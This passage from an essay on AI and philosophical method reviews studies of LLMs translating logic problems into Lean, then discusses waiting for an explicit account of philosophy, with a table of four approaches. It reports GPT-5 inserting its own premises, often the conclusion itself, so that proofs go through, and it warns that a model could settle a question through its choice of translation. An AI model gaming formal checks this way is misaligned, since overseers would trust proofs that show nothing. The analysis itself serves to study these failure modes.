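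Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 everyday-language logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. In the basic set-up, Lean accepted at least 94% of the models' output on average. The models' answers were right on 85–87% of one group of problems and 70–72% of the other. These figures don't exactly measure translation accuracy, because a model can translate correctly and fail to find a proof, or get the right answer from a bad translation. When a model answered "true" or "false" instead of "uncertain", it was right 94–98% of the time.

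The researchers also tried settling the translation before asking for the proof. GPT-5 then added its own premises in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers examined, the added premise was the conclusion itself. They could detect added premises by comparing the proof with the original translation, but mistakes in the translation itself are harder to find. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was checking for such errors, missed it.

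More feedback from a compiler doesn't necessarily help. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on a logic textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 proved 74.5% of the statements in one part of the test, but in another setting every model's pass rate fell below 10%. When models could revise their work, more of it compiled, but no more of it was correct. The compiler can detect a missing bracket, but it can't check whether the code matches the meaning of the text.

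Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, and translation will probably improve. But the tests use sentences with fairly definite meanings. To write a formula for "the system manipulated her", somebody has to decide what manipulation is, and a model could easily settle the whole question by how it translates the sentence. If it defined manipulation as giving false or irrelevant reasons, it could give a valid proof that the blood-pressure conversations are acceptable.

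### Should people wait for a full account?

The most obvious objection to waiting for a full account is that people have made little progress towards one, and even Dai thinks it may take decades. One critic in the online discussions accepts some work on metaphilosophy alongside other work, but thinks it has to aim for much less than solving all the problems. Otherwise, the critic worries, people could use the lack of a solution to justify very costly policies such as pausing AI.

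People proved theorems for more than two thousand years before logicians wrote down exact rules for proofs in the late nineteenth century, and the logicians needed plenty of good mathematics to study first. If philosophy is similar, humans and AIs may have to do better philosophy before anyone can give an explicit account of its method. But an AI system that acted on faulty philosophy might do lasting damage, which a faulty proof in 1700 rarely did.

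An explicit account could also be wrong. Even a logician as good as Gödel left a clause out of a definition, though a program could find the resulting contradiction because the definition was explicit. A mistake that doesn't lead to a contradiction is more dangerous, since it will pass every formal check. If developers built an AI around a precise but mistaken theory of manipulation, the AI would apply the mistake far more consistently than a human ethics committee would. The developers can reduce this risk by keeping the theory open to revision, but they then need a way to decide when to revise it.

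Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that there is no single right way to do philosophy. If so, writing down one method would favour some people's way of thinking over everyone else's. One reply in the online discussions is that this makes the work more urgent, because AIs would have no right answer to discover, and people would need to decide which approaches they endorse before handing the decisions to systems smarter than themselves. Training on examples and ratings also favours somebody's way of thinking, but less visibly.

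How long it makes sense to wait for an explicit account of philosophical method depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If the health service is still unsure about the blood-pressure conversations, it can use ordinary reminders for now, and if it starts the conversations, it can stop them later. It would be unreasonable to do without every AI system until philosophers have made their method explicit. The case for waiting is much stronger for decisions that could lead to value lock-in.

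### Comparing the four options

In the table, a "full account" is assumed to be correct and can be either a standard for judging philosophical arguments or an algorithm that produces them.

| Approach | Production | Assurance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | Fluent arguments and familiar objections | Very little, since bad philosophy can sound like good philosophy | May remove careless mistakes but keeps shared ones |
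| Imitation with feedback | Arguments that raters or graders prefer | No better than the judges, who may share errors or be easy to persuade | Repairs errors the judges recognise and can reinforce the others |
| Partial formal checking | Fills in steps once somebody supplies the premises | Shows that the conclusion follows, if the translation is faithful | Finds contradictions and hidden premises, but not which premise is false |
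| Full account | Little from a standard alone, much more from an algorithm | Gives people a way to judge answers they can't test | Shows where the sources departed from good reasoning |

Nobody has the last option, but the health service could start using the third now by requiring its system to write each argument in a valid form and mark every premise it hasn't argued for. The ethics officer would then judge a handful of sentences instead of a persuasive memo. She would still have to watch for loaded wording and for a definition of manipulation that assumes the answer.
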